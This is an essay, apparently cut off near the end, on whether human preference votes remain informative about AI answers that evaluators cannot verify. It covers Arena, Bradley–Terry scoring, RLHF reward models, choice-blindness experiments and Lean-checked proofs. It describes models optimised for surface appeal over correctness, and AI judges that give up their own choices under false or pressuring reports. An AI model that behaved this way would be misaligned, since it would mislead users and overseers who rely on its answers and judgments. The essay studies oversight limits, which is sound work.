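# Whether human preferences stay informative when AI outputs can no longer be checked

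## Background: checking an answer and choosing between two

In preference evaluation, a person sees two answers to the same request and picks the one she likes better. Companies use these choices to rank chatbots and to train them. In *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, Chip Huyen describes an odd case. A user asks a chatbot a mathematics question because she does not know the answer, and the chatbot gives her two conflicting answers and asks which she prefers. Suppose each is two pages long and reads like the work of a competent mathematician, but one concludes "yes" and the other "no". She cannot tell which is right. As Huyen remarks, if she could, she would not have asked. She can still pick one, and the company can still use her choice for ranking or training.

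Does that click carry any information about which answer is right, or only about which one she liked? The question matters more as AI systems take on work that fewer people can check. Huyen and others propose comparing answers as the fallback for such work. People use "evaluating AI" to mean several different things, so some definitions come first.

*Verification* means establishing whether an output is correct by a method that does not depend on how convincing the output looks. One of Huyen's examples is a program that should find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. If it returns anything except 5 for 15 and 20, it is wrong, however tidy the code. A *preference judgment* is an evaluator's choice of the best of two or more outputs. The evaluator may be a paid rater, an expert or an ordinary user. An *absolute rating* is a score or verdict that the evaluator gives to one output by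 itself, such as 7 out of 10 or "bad".

A preference judgment can rest on verification. If someone runs two programs, sees one crash and picks the other, her preference is as reliable as her test. The user with the two-page answers has run no test, so she can judge only by *surface appeal*, meaning the features an evaluator can see without verification: length, formatting, confidence, and agreement with what she already thought. She wants to know about *hidden quality*, the part of an output's worth that she cannot see without verification, above all whether it is correct.

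### Four verification limits

A *verification limit* is the point past which a given evaluator, with given time and tools, cannot verify an output. The definition is relative to the evaluator, time and tools because "humans can no longer check what AI produces" could mean at least four different things, and what would help in one case is useless in another.

Often the evaluator is able to check an answer but doesn't have enough time. Huyen's example is the summary of a book. Gibberish is easy to spot, but if the summary is coherent, the evaluator may have to read the book to tell whether it is accurate. Checking each summary takes her an afternoon, while the model can produce another in seconds. More hours or more evaluators would solve this problem.

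In other cases she lacks the expertise to check the answer, and more time would not help. Huyen notes that most people can spot a mistake in a first grader's sums, but few can do so in doctoral-level mathematics. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on the ten problems of First Proof, a challenge built from research-level mathematics. OpenAI conceded in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review. The remedy is to give the output to a specialist in the right subfield, who may be able to check it.

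Sometimes there is nobody to hand it to. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, consider tasks that need deep knowledge of several domains at once, while human experts specialise ever more narrowly as their fields get harder. Their cardiologist can look at a proposed diagnosis and state with confidence that the patient has no cardiovascular disease. She cannot name the disease that the patient does have. An oncologist can make the corresponding statement about cancer. Each of them rules something out, and no single one can certify the answer that remains. (A team of specialists might still do it, so this is a milder form of the limit than the one where no group of humans could follow the output at all. Mathematics has lately supplied examples of the harsher form.)

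Finally, the fact that would settle the question may not exist yet. Suppose two models advise a 40-year-old woman on her pension, and one recommends shares while the other recommends bonds. Even the best economist, given a year, could only check the arithmetic and criticise the assumptions, not establish which plan will leave the woman richer at 70. Chess presents a smaller version of this problem, since, as Huyen points out, the result of a game is easier to evaluate than the strength of one move. Waiting removes this limit, but the answer may come too late to be useful.

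In practice, several of these limits can apply at once. A family doctor reading an AI-written treatment plan for a rare tumour has ten minutes, is not an oncologist, and cannot confirm five-year survival until five years have passed. Only one of the four limits, the absence of any capable human expert, has much to do with AI outperforming people. The other three already applied when people first asked chatbots about subjects they did not know.

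### Proofs that nobody can read and a machine can check

Mathematics in 2026 shows that an output can be verified even if no human can understand it.

The reason is Lean, a programming language in which mathematical proofs are written as code. Its kernel, a small program at its core, checks each step against basic logical axioms. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that such formal proofs are meant to remove expertise and persuasion from the process, which is almost the definition of verification given above. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives two reasons to trust one computer to check another's work. The kernel is old-fashioned software that follows its instructions exactly, with nothing statistical about it, and programmers have written versions of it in several languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to recur in the next.

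On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published a batch of mathematics produced by an unreleased internal model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the 722 manuscripts covered 372 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promised Lean versions of "many of the proofs", with more to follow. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 open problems, and it claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. They put the share with a complete Lean certificate at 42%, while Quanta Magazine puts it at about a third.

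For one release, one model produced some proofs that a machine had checked and a larger number that no machine had. Problems appeared within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error. Retraction Watch reports that the error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. Another fourteen needed repairs. Leech and colleagues call that normal for work at the frontier of mathematics, and it probably is. But a reader on 6 October could not have told from the papers' appearance which ones the sign error affected.

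At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) could report little about outside confirmation beyond what mathematicians expected. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results without Lean verification, which make up more than half of the total. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and an authority on Lean, went through thirty manuscripts in his area in the first days. He found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), and predicted that acceptance would take time.

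For one of the most prominent results, a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, the news is stranger. The number theorist Dongryul Kim found that the result spared him technical difficulties in his own research. At the end of November the proof still awaited checking, and Kim said that he did not know whether anyone understood it. (This comes at second hand, from 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times report.)

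Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University thought some of the manuscripts were so badly written that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. He is an expert, but he was reacting to the writing, and a proof can be correct or contain a sign error however well it is written.

A Lean certificate guarantees only that the code proves the statement in the code. Somebody still has to check that this statement is the one mathematicians care about, and Leech and colleagues wrote that, as of 10 October, nobody had done so for the new release. Nor does the certificate cover an accompanying paper in ordinary mathematical prose. In September, OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, with both a paper and Lean code. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team under Anders Hansen of the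 University of Cambridge, compares the two and finds that the code often imposes stronger conditions on the derivatives of functions than the corresponding results in the paper do. A mathematician who reads the paper to learn from it is therefore reading an argument that nobody has verified. Hansen thinks that the code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI allows that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

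The clearest case came in November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. He released it as about 17 million lines of Lean. Printed out as ordinary mathematics, he says, it would be far too long for any human to check. Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared full confidence in it, after four checks:

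1. The statement of the hypothesis was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was exactly the Mathlib statement.
4. Several proof checkers, by different people and in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

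Here, only the first item still needs human judgment, and it is short enough to read. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge admits he presented a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it, and the argument was still verified.

Nobody needs to vote on whether that proof is correct. The same holds for much computer code, which programmers can test by running it. Such checks are possible only where someone can specify precisely in advance what counts as success, and for a great many requests nobody can. Huyen's example is the request for a good essay. No kernel checks legal advice, a diagnosis, a summary of a long report, or a plan for a small business, so evaluating them depends on preference judgments, if it is possible at all.

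### Credence goods

Economists have studied a similar problem for half a century, that of buyers who cannot judge what they have bought. Phillip Nelson (1970), in *Information and Consumer Behavior*, distinguished qualities a buyer can inspect before paying, such as the colour of a dress, from those she discovers only by using the product, such as the taste of tinned tuna. Economists call the first type of product a *search good* and the second an *experience good*. Michael Darby and Edi Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added the *credence good*, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after use unless she pays for further information. Their example is the removal of an appendix. The patient recovers in the same way whether or not the organ was diseased, so she cannot tell from her recovery whether she needed the operation. Similarly, a car owner whose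 car runs after a repair does not learn whether it would have run without the new part.

A single AI answer can have qualities of all three types. A user sees at a glance how long it is and whether the tone is friendly. If it contains a recipe or code, she finds out whether it works when she tries it. If it contains advice on the wording of a contract and no dispute arises, she will never know whether the wording would have protected her.

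The distinction affects whether bad sellers lose customers. A restaurant with bad food loses its customers because they can taste the food, but a garage that fits unnecessary parts can keep its customers for years, and they may recommend it to friends. Darby and Karni were interested in fraud because the mechanic who diagnoses the fault also sells the repair and knows more than the customer. An AI model is in a comparable position, even without dishonest intent, because it supplies both the answer and the explanation of why the answer is right.

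Here too, "cannot judge" means that checking would take too much time, money or expertise. A pathologist could examine the appendix, and a second mechanic could look at the engine. Similarly, an answer that a reader lacks the time or training to verify is a credence good for her, but may not be one for a specialist. Advice whose outcome is thirty years off is closer to a very slow experience good. Unlike most of the buyers economists described, people who compare AI answers often do so right after reading them, before they have used either one. At that point they can't yet judge even an experience quality, such as whether the recipe works.

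### How Arena collects votes

The best-known collection of preference judgments is Arena, a public website started by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena. A visitor types in any request, two unnamed models answer side by side, and she votes for the better response. She can also call a tie, say that neither answer is good enough, or leave without voting. Arena's public leaderboard counts only the votes from this anonymous "battle" mode. In other modes, visitors choose the models themselves. Arena keeps those votes for research but leaves them out of the ranking because the visitor knows which model wrote each answer.

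Hiding the names removes bias from brand loyalty, but not bias from length or a confident tone. LMArena says it has evaluated over 400 models on tens of millions of these battles. It says that about 70% of each month's prompts are new, which makes it hard for a company to prepare a model for the test, and it shows new and top-ranked models more often so that their scores settle sooner. It does not pay voters, and argues that their votes are high quality because they come from genuine interest. Interest may well make people read more carefully, but it does not enable them to verify a proof.

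LMArena describes the leaderboard as a record of which models people prefer, which is a narrower claim than saying those models are more often right. LMArena also says the votes have already changed which models companies release. Many developers collect comparisons inside their own products too, as ChatGPT does when it shows a user two answers side by side.

### From votes to scores: the Bradley–Terry model

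No visitor compares all the models, and most pairs of models meet only some of the time. To get from scattered votes to a ranking, Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor a positive number, its strength $s$, and assumes that the chance of A winning against B is A's share of their combined strength:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{s_A}{s_A + s_B}$$

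Leaderboards usually show strengths on a logarithmic scale borrowed from chess, with $R = 400 \log_{10} s$ plus a constant. The same formula then reads

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Suppose voters compare models A and B a hundred times and choose A 60 times. The best estimate of the ratio of their strengths is 60 to 40, or 1.5, which is equivalent to a lead of 70 points. The *preference margin*, the distance of the vote share from an even split, is 10 percentage points. Now suppose B beats a third model, C, by 60 to 40 as well. Nobody has compared A with C, but the formula implies that A is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as strong as C, so A should win 2.25 out of every 3.25 votes, or 69%, and its score is 141 points higher. Real votes never fit together this neatly, so the software calculates the scores that make the votes actually cast most probable.

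If A wins 60 of 100 votes, its true lead over B could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 144 points. If it wins 6,000 of 10,000, the range narrows to roughly 63 to 77. The extra votes only make the estimate of how often people choose A more precise, so if people choose A for its confident tone, the result is a more precise measure of that tone's appeal.

The scores are also relative, because the formula uses only the differences between them. Adding 500 points to every model's score changes none of the predictions. A leaderboard can therefore look the same whether all the models answer a certain kind of question correctly or all get it wrong. Arena's visitors can report that both answers are bad, which is a limited absolute rating, but the basic formula accepts only wins and losses. An analyst has to count such a verdict as a draw or discard it, and either way the scores lose the information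 that both answers failed.

### From preferences to training: RLHF

Arena uses votes to rank existing models. Developers also use preferences to change a model, through a three-step method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

The developer first collects comparisons by having the model write two or more answers to each of many prompts and asking evaluators to choose between them. Some developers have evaluators rank several answers at a time, which is efficient because ranking four answers produces six pairwise comparisons.

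Human evaluators are far too slow to judge every answer that a model produces during training, so the developer next trains a substitute for them. This *reward model* is a neural network that takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single number, $r(x, y)$. At the start the numbers are meaningless. Training adjusts the network so that the answer which the evaluator chose, $y_w$, gets a higher number than the one she rejected, $y_l$. The usual measure of error is

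$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where $\sigma$ turns the gap between the two numbers into a probability. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with single answers as the competitors and natural logarithms for the scale. A gap of about 0.41 corresponds to the 60% chance of winning in the example above. The error is small when the reward model gave a high probability to the choice that the evaluator made, and large when it confidently predicted the opposite.

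The last step is the training of the chatbot itself. It writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for straying from the original model, so that the quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0\big)$$

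Here $\pi$ is the chatbot in training, $\pi_0$ is the version it started from, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far their answers have diverged, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for diverging. The penalty is there because the reward model was trained only on the sort of answers that evaluators saw, so its scores for very different answers are unreliable.

Yin and colleagues observe that RLHF, like other common ways of training models to behave as intended, assumes that people can supervise reliably. None of the three steps tests whether they can. The record of a comparison usually contains a prompt, the answer the evaluator chose and the one she rejected. If a professor worked through the mathematics before choosing, and the user with the two-page answers guessed, their records have the same form, and the reward model learns from both in the same way.

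## The argument that comparison survives when checking fails

Huyen recommends testing an output directly wherever a test exists. For other requests, she discusses asking another AI model to judge the output or asking someone to compare it with another output. To support comparison, she notes that she might not be able to give a song a score but can tell which of two songs she likes more. She argues that when models surpass people, evaluators may find it impossible to give the models' answers concrete scores but "might still be able to detect the difference". In that case, she says, comparison might be the only option left.

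By the end of her article, Huyen makes the stronger claim that people can still tell which outcome is *better* on many tasks whose outcomes they cannot effectively evaluate. But someone can notice that one proof concludes "yes" and the other "no" without knowing which proof is better. To get from noticing a difference to judging which is better, Huyen relies on a passage in a paper by Meta's AI researchers.

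### The passage in the Llama 2 paper

*Llama 2* (Touvron et al., 2023) describes how Meta trained a family of language models and the chatbots based on them. It also explains why the team came to rely on comparisons rather than on answers that people wrote for the chatbot to imitate. Even skilled people write unevenly, and a model that imitates them can be no better than the best writer among them. Comparison removes this limit because evaluators can give useful feedback by choosing between two answers, even if none of them could have written either one. The paper's analogy is art, which people can appreciate and criticise without being accomplished artists.

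Huyen reports the passage accurately, but it supports less than she needs. It describes evaluators who could not have written an answer, while her argument concerns evaluators who cannot check one. Someone who could never write a good sonnet may still see everything that matters in one, but people who could never write a proof in number theory usually can't tell whether it is correct. The passage also contrasts comparing with writing, whereas Huyen contrasts comparing with scoring. Scoring still worked in Meta's project, where three evaluators rated answers on a seven-point scale and their ratings matched the reward model's scores well.

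The evidence in the passage is thin. One graph shows the scores of successive versions of the chatbot, with the worst answers gradually disappearing. Those scores come from a reward model that learned from the comparisons, so they show that training moved the chatbot towards what evaluators chose, but they don't independently measure whether the choices were good. The team "posit", citing two other papers, that comparisons lifted language models above human writers. They came closest to checking this directly earlier in the project, when they examined 180 examples and found that a model trained on human-written answers often wrote as well as the humans. When Meta later asked people to compare its finished chatbots with competitors on about 4,000 prompts, the set included no coding or reasoning prompts, where a fluent answer can most easily be wrong.

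So the passage is a plausible remark about writing. Huyen's argument depends on four more general premises:

1. Evaluators who cannot verify two outputs can still detect a difference between them.
2. Comparing two outputs is easier than scoring one, and gives steadier results.
3. The difference that evaluators detect tracks quality, so the output they choose is usually the better one.
4. Judging an output is easier than producing it.

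### Detecting a difference

Meta's data give some reason to doubt that evaluators will keep seeing differences as models improve. Evaluators marked each answer they chose as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure". Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons in fourteen batches and kept retraining the chatbot as they came in. Over the batches, the share marked "negligibly better / unsure" rose sharply and the share marked "significantly better" fell.

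Touvron and colleagues attribute this to the chatbot's progress, since it is hard to choose between two equally good answers. They may be right, because both answers came from variants of Meta's own models and the real gaps between them may have narrowed. Meta had also asked evaluators to write harder prompts over time, and new evaluators kept joining. But an evaluator who misses a real difference ticks the same box as one who sees two equally good answers, and the data don't distinguish the two cases. Huyen argues that comparison, unlike a benchmark with a maximum score, stays informative as long as stronger models keep arriving, but this holds only if evaluators can see that the new models are stronger.

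Agreement between evaluators followed the same pattern. When three people independently compared the same two answers for helpfulness, their agreement ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was higher when one model was clearly more popular than when the two were about equally popular.

Psychology offers a more direct challenge. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between faces, then secretly swapped the chosen face for the other one. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps, and many gave confident reasons for a choice they had never made. Psychologists call this *choice blindness*. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the swap with people comparing AI answers.

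Wu recruited fifty participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each participant read twenty pairs of short chatbot answers from a public dataset and chose the better answer in each pair. After half of the choices, a new page showed an answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. Four times per participant, the page showed the answer they had rejected.

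Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. Thirty-nine of the fifty missed all four of theirs. One of them had compared two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star and chosen the one that connected the name with the planet Venus. The other answer stated that Lucifer *is* a planet. When shown that answer instead, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

These people may still have seen a difference when they chose. The new page contained only one answer, so to catch the swap they had to remember what they had read a moment before. Some did retain something, since 69 of the 200 justifications gave reasons that fitted the answer they had originally picked and not the one on the screen. Another 42 drew on the substituted text, and 71 were so vague that they could have applied to either ("Good response. I like it"). Wu also notes that professional evaluators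 often keep both answers in view and seldom have to write justifications.

The experiment does show that many choices rest on an impression too weak to last until the next page. Someone who had run two programs and seen one crash would probably notice if a website told her she had chosen the one that crashed. The materials were also easy, at most 500 characters long and mostly about everyday subjects. Even so, participants' choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

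A developer might not notice how unstable such choices are. In a second experiment, Wu trained reward models on the same dataset after reversing some of the recorded choices. Reversing 10% of them lowered the smaller reward model's accuracy on new pairs by only 0.9 percentage points, which few quality checks would catch. Reversing the 30% where one answer was most clearly ahead left the reward model largely able to tell answers apart, but reversing the 30% closest to a tie nearly destroyed that ability. Human evaluators are probably least sure of themselves on close pairs, and if so, their mistakes fall where they do the most damage to the reward model.

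Handing the comparison to an AI judge doesn't help much either. Wu had fifteen language models choose between answers, then calmly told each that it had chosen the other one. Nine of them nearly always objected, but some models did so only when they could look back at their own written reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, one of the nine, accepted the false report 1.5% of the time with its reasoning in the record and 51.7% of the time when the record contained only its choice. In another test, Wu described the choice correctly but added that the other answer was much better. Among the thirteen models for which this test ran properly, the median model gave up its choice in 91.4% of cases.

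### Comparing and scoring

The idea that comparison is steadier than scoring is almost a century old. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone published what he called a law of comparative judgment. He assumed that a thing does not make the same impression every time someone judges it. The impressions vary around an average $\mu$ with a spread $\sigma$, and a person who compares A with B picks whichever makes the stronger impression at that moment. The probability that she picks A is then

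$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two impressions. (The Bradley–Terry model has much the same structure, with a logistic curve in place of the normal one.)

Side-by-side judgments can be steady because an evaluator's impressions of the two answers are correlated. A tired evaluator thinks less of both answers, so most of the effect of her mood cancels out when she compares them. Suppose her average impression of A is half a unit higher than her average impression of B, and each impression has a standard deviation of one unit. If the impressions vary independently, she picks A 64% of the time. If their correlation is 0.8, she picks A 79% of the time. When she scores A alone, there is no second impression to cancel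 the effect of her mood, so being tired lowers the score.

Arena's votes provide a large natural test of this. Users often complain that a chatbot has got worse, and sometimes the company has changed it. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) asked whether the users had changed instead. They used 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed throughout. On their account, a voter declares both answers bad when neither reaches some threshold, and otherwise picks the one she thinks is better. If voters' thresholds rise, "both are bad" should become more common for the same two models, while the winner among the remaining votes should stay the same.

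That is roughly what happened. For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all 14 pairs that had many votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. In 2024, when 92% of the votes were cast, it rose by 1.91 points a month. Over the same months, the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner had a trend of 0.00. Given the uncertainty in that estimate, this share could have risen or fallen by about two points by August, while the "both are bad" share rose by about 14 points.

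Chen and colleagues tested other explanations for the rise. It remained after they accounted for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts, and it continued during periods when Arena's interface did not change. It also appeared when they followed the same voters over time, so changes in who voted cannot be the whole reason. Newcomers in 2024 were harsher on their first recorded vote than newcomers in 2023, presumably because they had already used better chatbots elsewhere. We cannot tell from the votes whether people demanded more or looked more closely and found more flaws.

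This is good evidence that comparison is steadier, with some qualifications. The stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points during 2023, although there were few votes then and they covered a small set of early models. Absolute ratings can also be corrected for drift. When Chen and colleagues subtracted the monthly drift they measured on other unchanged models, the average rise for a given model shrank from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. An organisation that keeps a few old models in its tests can therefore go on using absolute ratings even where standards move.

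Comparing answers does not always produce more agreement than rating them singly. Meta's evaluators rated the safety of single answers on a five-point scale with a written definition for each point, and their agreement ranged from 0.70 to 0.95, against 0.37 to 0.55 for comparing helpfulness. Safety is probably easier to agree on, and most of the answers were safe, but the gap suggests that a clear question can matter more than whether the evaluator sees one answer or two.

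### Why steady choices can be wrong

*Reliability* is whether repeated judgments agree, and *validity* is whether they measure what people take them to measure. Someone who always picks the longer of two answers is perfectly reliable. The Arena study is about reliability. Chen and colleagues identify the stronger model in each pair by its Bradley–Terry score, which they calculate from the votes, and their voting log contains no prompts or answers. They therefore show that voters kept preferring the models that the votes ranked higher. The trend would have been just as flat if people had chosen the more confident answer in January and again in August.

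The point can be made with a little algebra. Suppose an evaluator's impression of an answer is the sum of its hidden quality $h$, its surface appeal $s$, and her mood or standards on the day, $m$. The difference between her impressions of A and B is

$$(h_A + s_A + m) - (h_B + s_B + m) = (h_A - h_B) + (s_A - s_B)$$

Comparison is steady because it removes $m$, but it does not remove surface appeal, because that differs between the answers. If she cannot perceive hidden quality at all, the first bracket does not affect her impression and she chooses on surface appeal alone. Her choice is then informative about correctness only if appealing answers also tend to be correct. That may often be so, since someone who knows a subject well usually explains it more clearly. But it depends on the answers, and comparing them more carefully won't make it true.

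### Taste and truth

How much this matters depends on why someone is asking for the preference. When Huyen says which of two songs she likes more, her preference is what a music service wants to know, and there is no further fact about which song she really likes more. In matters of taste, the premise that preferences track quality is true almost by definition, and even choice blindness mainly shows that tastes can change.

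When a question is factual, a preference is at best evidence about which answer is correct. Huyen gives the example of a user who asks whether radiation from mobile phones is linked to brain tumours and is offered a "yes" and a "no" to choose from. Votes do not settle whether phones cause tumours, and Huyen warns that a company that trains on them may teach its model to misbehave. She writes that many questions should be answered by correctness instead of preference.

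Given that warning, her argument supports much less than it seemed to. Her song and Meta's art critic both involve matters of taste, or close to it, but the cases that make people worry about evaluating superhuman models, such as proofs and diagnoses, are mostly matters of fact. The argument's success with songs gives no reason to expect it to work for diagnosing tumours.

Most requests involve both things the user can judge and things she can't. Suppose a tenant asks for a letter to her landlord and receives two drafts. She is the best judge of whether the letter should sound friendly or stern, but a poor judge of whether its notice period is legally correct, which is why she asked. When she clicks on the draft she prefers, the company that records her choice cannot tell how much of it was based on tone and how much on law.

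Kazeev and Phan (2026) propose in *Position* that preferences decide matters of presentation, such as language and register, and the many trade-offs on which people legitimately differ. Factual accuracy would be part of a minimum standard that preferences cannot lower, and developers would measure it with benchmarks and forecasting scores rather than evaluators' approval. Similarly, a business plan should be judged by criteria fixed in advance, such as whether the business survives. The choice of criterion can itself depend on values, since one person may judge advice about education by later earnings and another by independence.

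Their reason is partly that people say they generally want an AI that gets the facts right, but when choosing between two particular answers, they tend to reward the one that fits what they already believe. Kazeev and Phan discuss asking evaluators what they would prefer if a given belief turned out to be false. They consider this only a partial improvement, because evaluators' existing beliefs still influence their replies. They add that evaluators who don't know enough to judge an answer go by its fluency, confidence and length. A later section examines these effects.

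This workshop position paper relies on other people's experiments, but the division it proposes is sensible. Its weakness is that benchmarks need known answers and forecasts need time, and both may be missing past the verification limit. In the pension example from the previous section, the floor would forbid the company from treating the customer's preference as proof that the advice is sound, but there would be no other proof until she is 70.

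### Move 37

There is some evidence that preferences can track quality when the subject is a matter of fact. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions, the largest Llama 2 model gave truthful and informative answers 50% of the time before Meta turned it into a chatbot and 64% afterwards. The training included human-written examples as well as comparisons, so the improvement cannot all be credited to the comparisons. The questions also have known answers, many of which an evaluator could have looked up. An output better than anything the evaluators know how to recognise would be a harder test.

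The best-known example comes from the board game Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it played on the fifth line from the edge, where a professional would hardly have considered playing at that stage. The move baffled expert commentators, and some at first suspected a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and professionals came to admire the move as one of the finest of the match.

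If someone had stopped the game at that point and asked a panel of professionals to choose between move 37 and a conventional alternative, they would have seen the difference at once. They would probably have agreed with one another, and they would have voted the same way an hour later. Most would presumably have chosen the conventional move on first sight. The panel would have passed every test of detection and steadiness while picking the wrong move, and a program trained to win such votes would have learned not to play move 37. AlphaGo could learn to play it because its training rewarded winning games, which a computer can verify.

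One famous move is little evidence of how often this happens, and people remember move 37 because it turned out well. On ordinary moves, a professional's preference is very informative. AlphaGo's victory did not by itself show that move 37 was good, since a player can win despite a weak move. In the fourth game, which AlphaGo lost, it played moves that looked like mistakes to the commentators and really were mistakes. The case is hard for her argument because the commentators' doubts looked alike in the two games, so they could not have used their sense of strangeness to tell the brilliant move from the blunders. If a model surpasses its evaluators, its best outputs and some of its worst will both look strange to them, and those are the outputs on which the company most needs their judgment.

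### Judging and producing

The remaining premise is that judging is easier than producing. Huyen presents this as an assumption that is still an open question and would be excellent news if true. The argument she reports for it is that people who could never compose a song still have opinions on which songs are good.

If people can recognise better answers than they can write, training can take a model beyond the abilities of its evaluators. In Meta's procedure, the chatbot wrote several answers to a prompt, the reward model scored them, and the chatbot was then trained on the highest-scoring ones. Suppose an evaluator could write an essay worth 6 out of 10, and the chatbot writes ten essays worth between 3 and 8. The chatbot can learn from the 8 even if no evaluator could have written it, as long as the evaluators' choices have taught the reward model to recognise it. Repeating this with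 each improved version of the chatbot can keep making the essays better for as long as evaluators can recognise the better ones.

The song example makes that last condition look easier to meet than it often is. People can have an opinion about anything, including a proof in number theory, but the procedure requires a correct opinion, and how hard that is to form varies enormously. Anyone can check whether a program returns 5 for 15 and 20, even if they could not have written it. Checking a summary of a book can take most of the work of writing one. Checking Alpöge's 17 million lines of Lean was far easier than discovering the proof, but only because software did the checking. A human reader asked whether she preferred that proof to a rival one of the same length could not have given a useful opinion.

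Finding a mistake can even be harder than making one. A model can produce a long argument with a wrong sign in it in seconds, and a specialist may need days to find the error. An evaluator may be able to find it with help. Huyen cites an experiment in which people questioned a model, looked for inconsistencies and reviewed several of its answers before reaching their own. But they were investigating the answers, which is much more work than saying which of two they prefer.

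## How much information a preference carries

An evaluator compares two answers to a question she cannot check. Answer A is correct, and answer B is wrong but better written. An extension of the Bradley–Terry model gives hidden quality and surface appeal separate weights in her choice:

$$P(A \text{ chosen}) = \sigma(a\,\Delta q + b\,\Delta s)$$

Here $\Delta q$ is A's lead over B in hidden quality, and $\Delta s$ is its lead in surface appeal. The weight $a$ is how much hidden quality influences her choice, and $b$ is how much surface appeal does. The logistic function $\sigma$, which reward models also use, turns the total into a probability, so 0 becomes 50%, 1 becomes 73% and −1 becomes 27%.

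Suppose A leads by one unit in quality, B leads by one unit in surface appeal, and $b$ is 1. A specialist with a free afternoon might have an $a$ of 2 and choose A 73% of the time. If she has only ten minutes, her $a$ might drop to 1. The two influences then cancel out, and she is equally likely to choose either answer. A layperson who can't verify anything has an $a$ of 0 and chooses A only 27% of the time.

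As an evaluator passes her verification limit, $a$ falls towards zero. There is no reason to expect $b$ to fall too, because anyone can notice that an answer is long, tidy or confidently worded. In the example, specialists favoured the correct answer 73 to 27, and laypeople favoured the wrong one by the same margin. A company that sees only the votes finds an equally clear winner in both cases, so a large margin is no evidence that the voters could judge quality.

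The company also cannot work out $a$ and $b$ from the votes, because each vote depends only on the total. It could estimate them from questions whose answers it knows, but some evaluators can often check those questions too, so $a$ is probably higher on them than on the questions the company cannot check. Measuring surface appeal and subtracting its effect helps only if $a$ is above zero, because otherwise nothing is left after the subtraction.

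When $a$ is zero, a vote is only as informative about correctness as good writing is. Suppose the better-written answer is correct in 60% of pairs, and an evaluator chooses it 73% of the time. She is then right in 0.6 × 0.73 + 0.4 × 0.27, or about 55%, of cases. If the better-written answer is correct in only 40% of pairs and she judges the same way, she is right about 45% of the time.

### From one vote to a majority

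The best argument for collecting many weak judgments is the *Condorcet jury theorem*, which the French mathematician Condorcet proved in 1785. It shows that evaluators who are not much use alone can be useful in a large group. If 101 people who are each right 55% of the time vote independently on which of two answers is correct, the majority is right about 84% of the time. With 1,001 people, the majority is right 99.9% of the time.

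The theorem also implies that adding votes makes the majority less accurate when each evaluator is right less than half the time. If each is right 45% of the time, the majority of 101 evaluators is right only about 16% of the time, and the majority of 1,001 is right less than 0.1% of the time.

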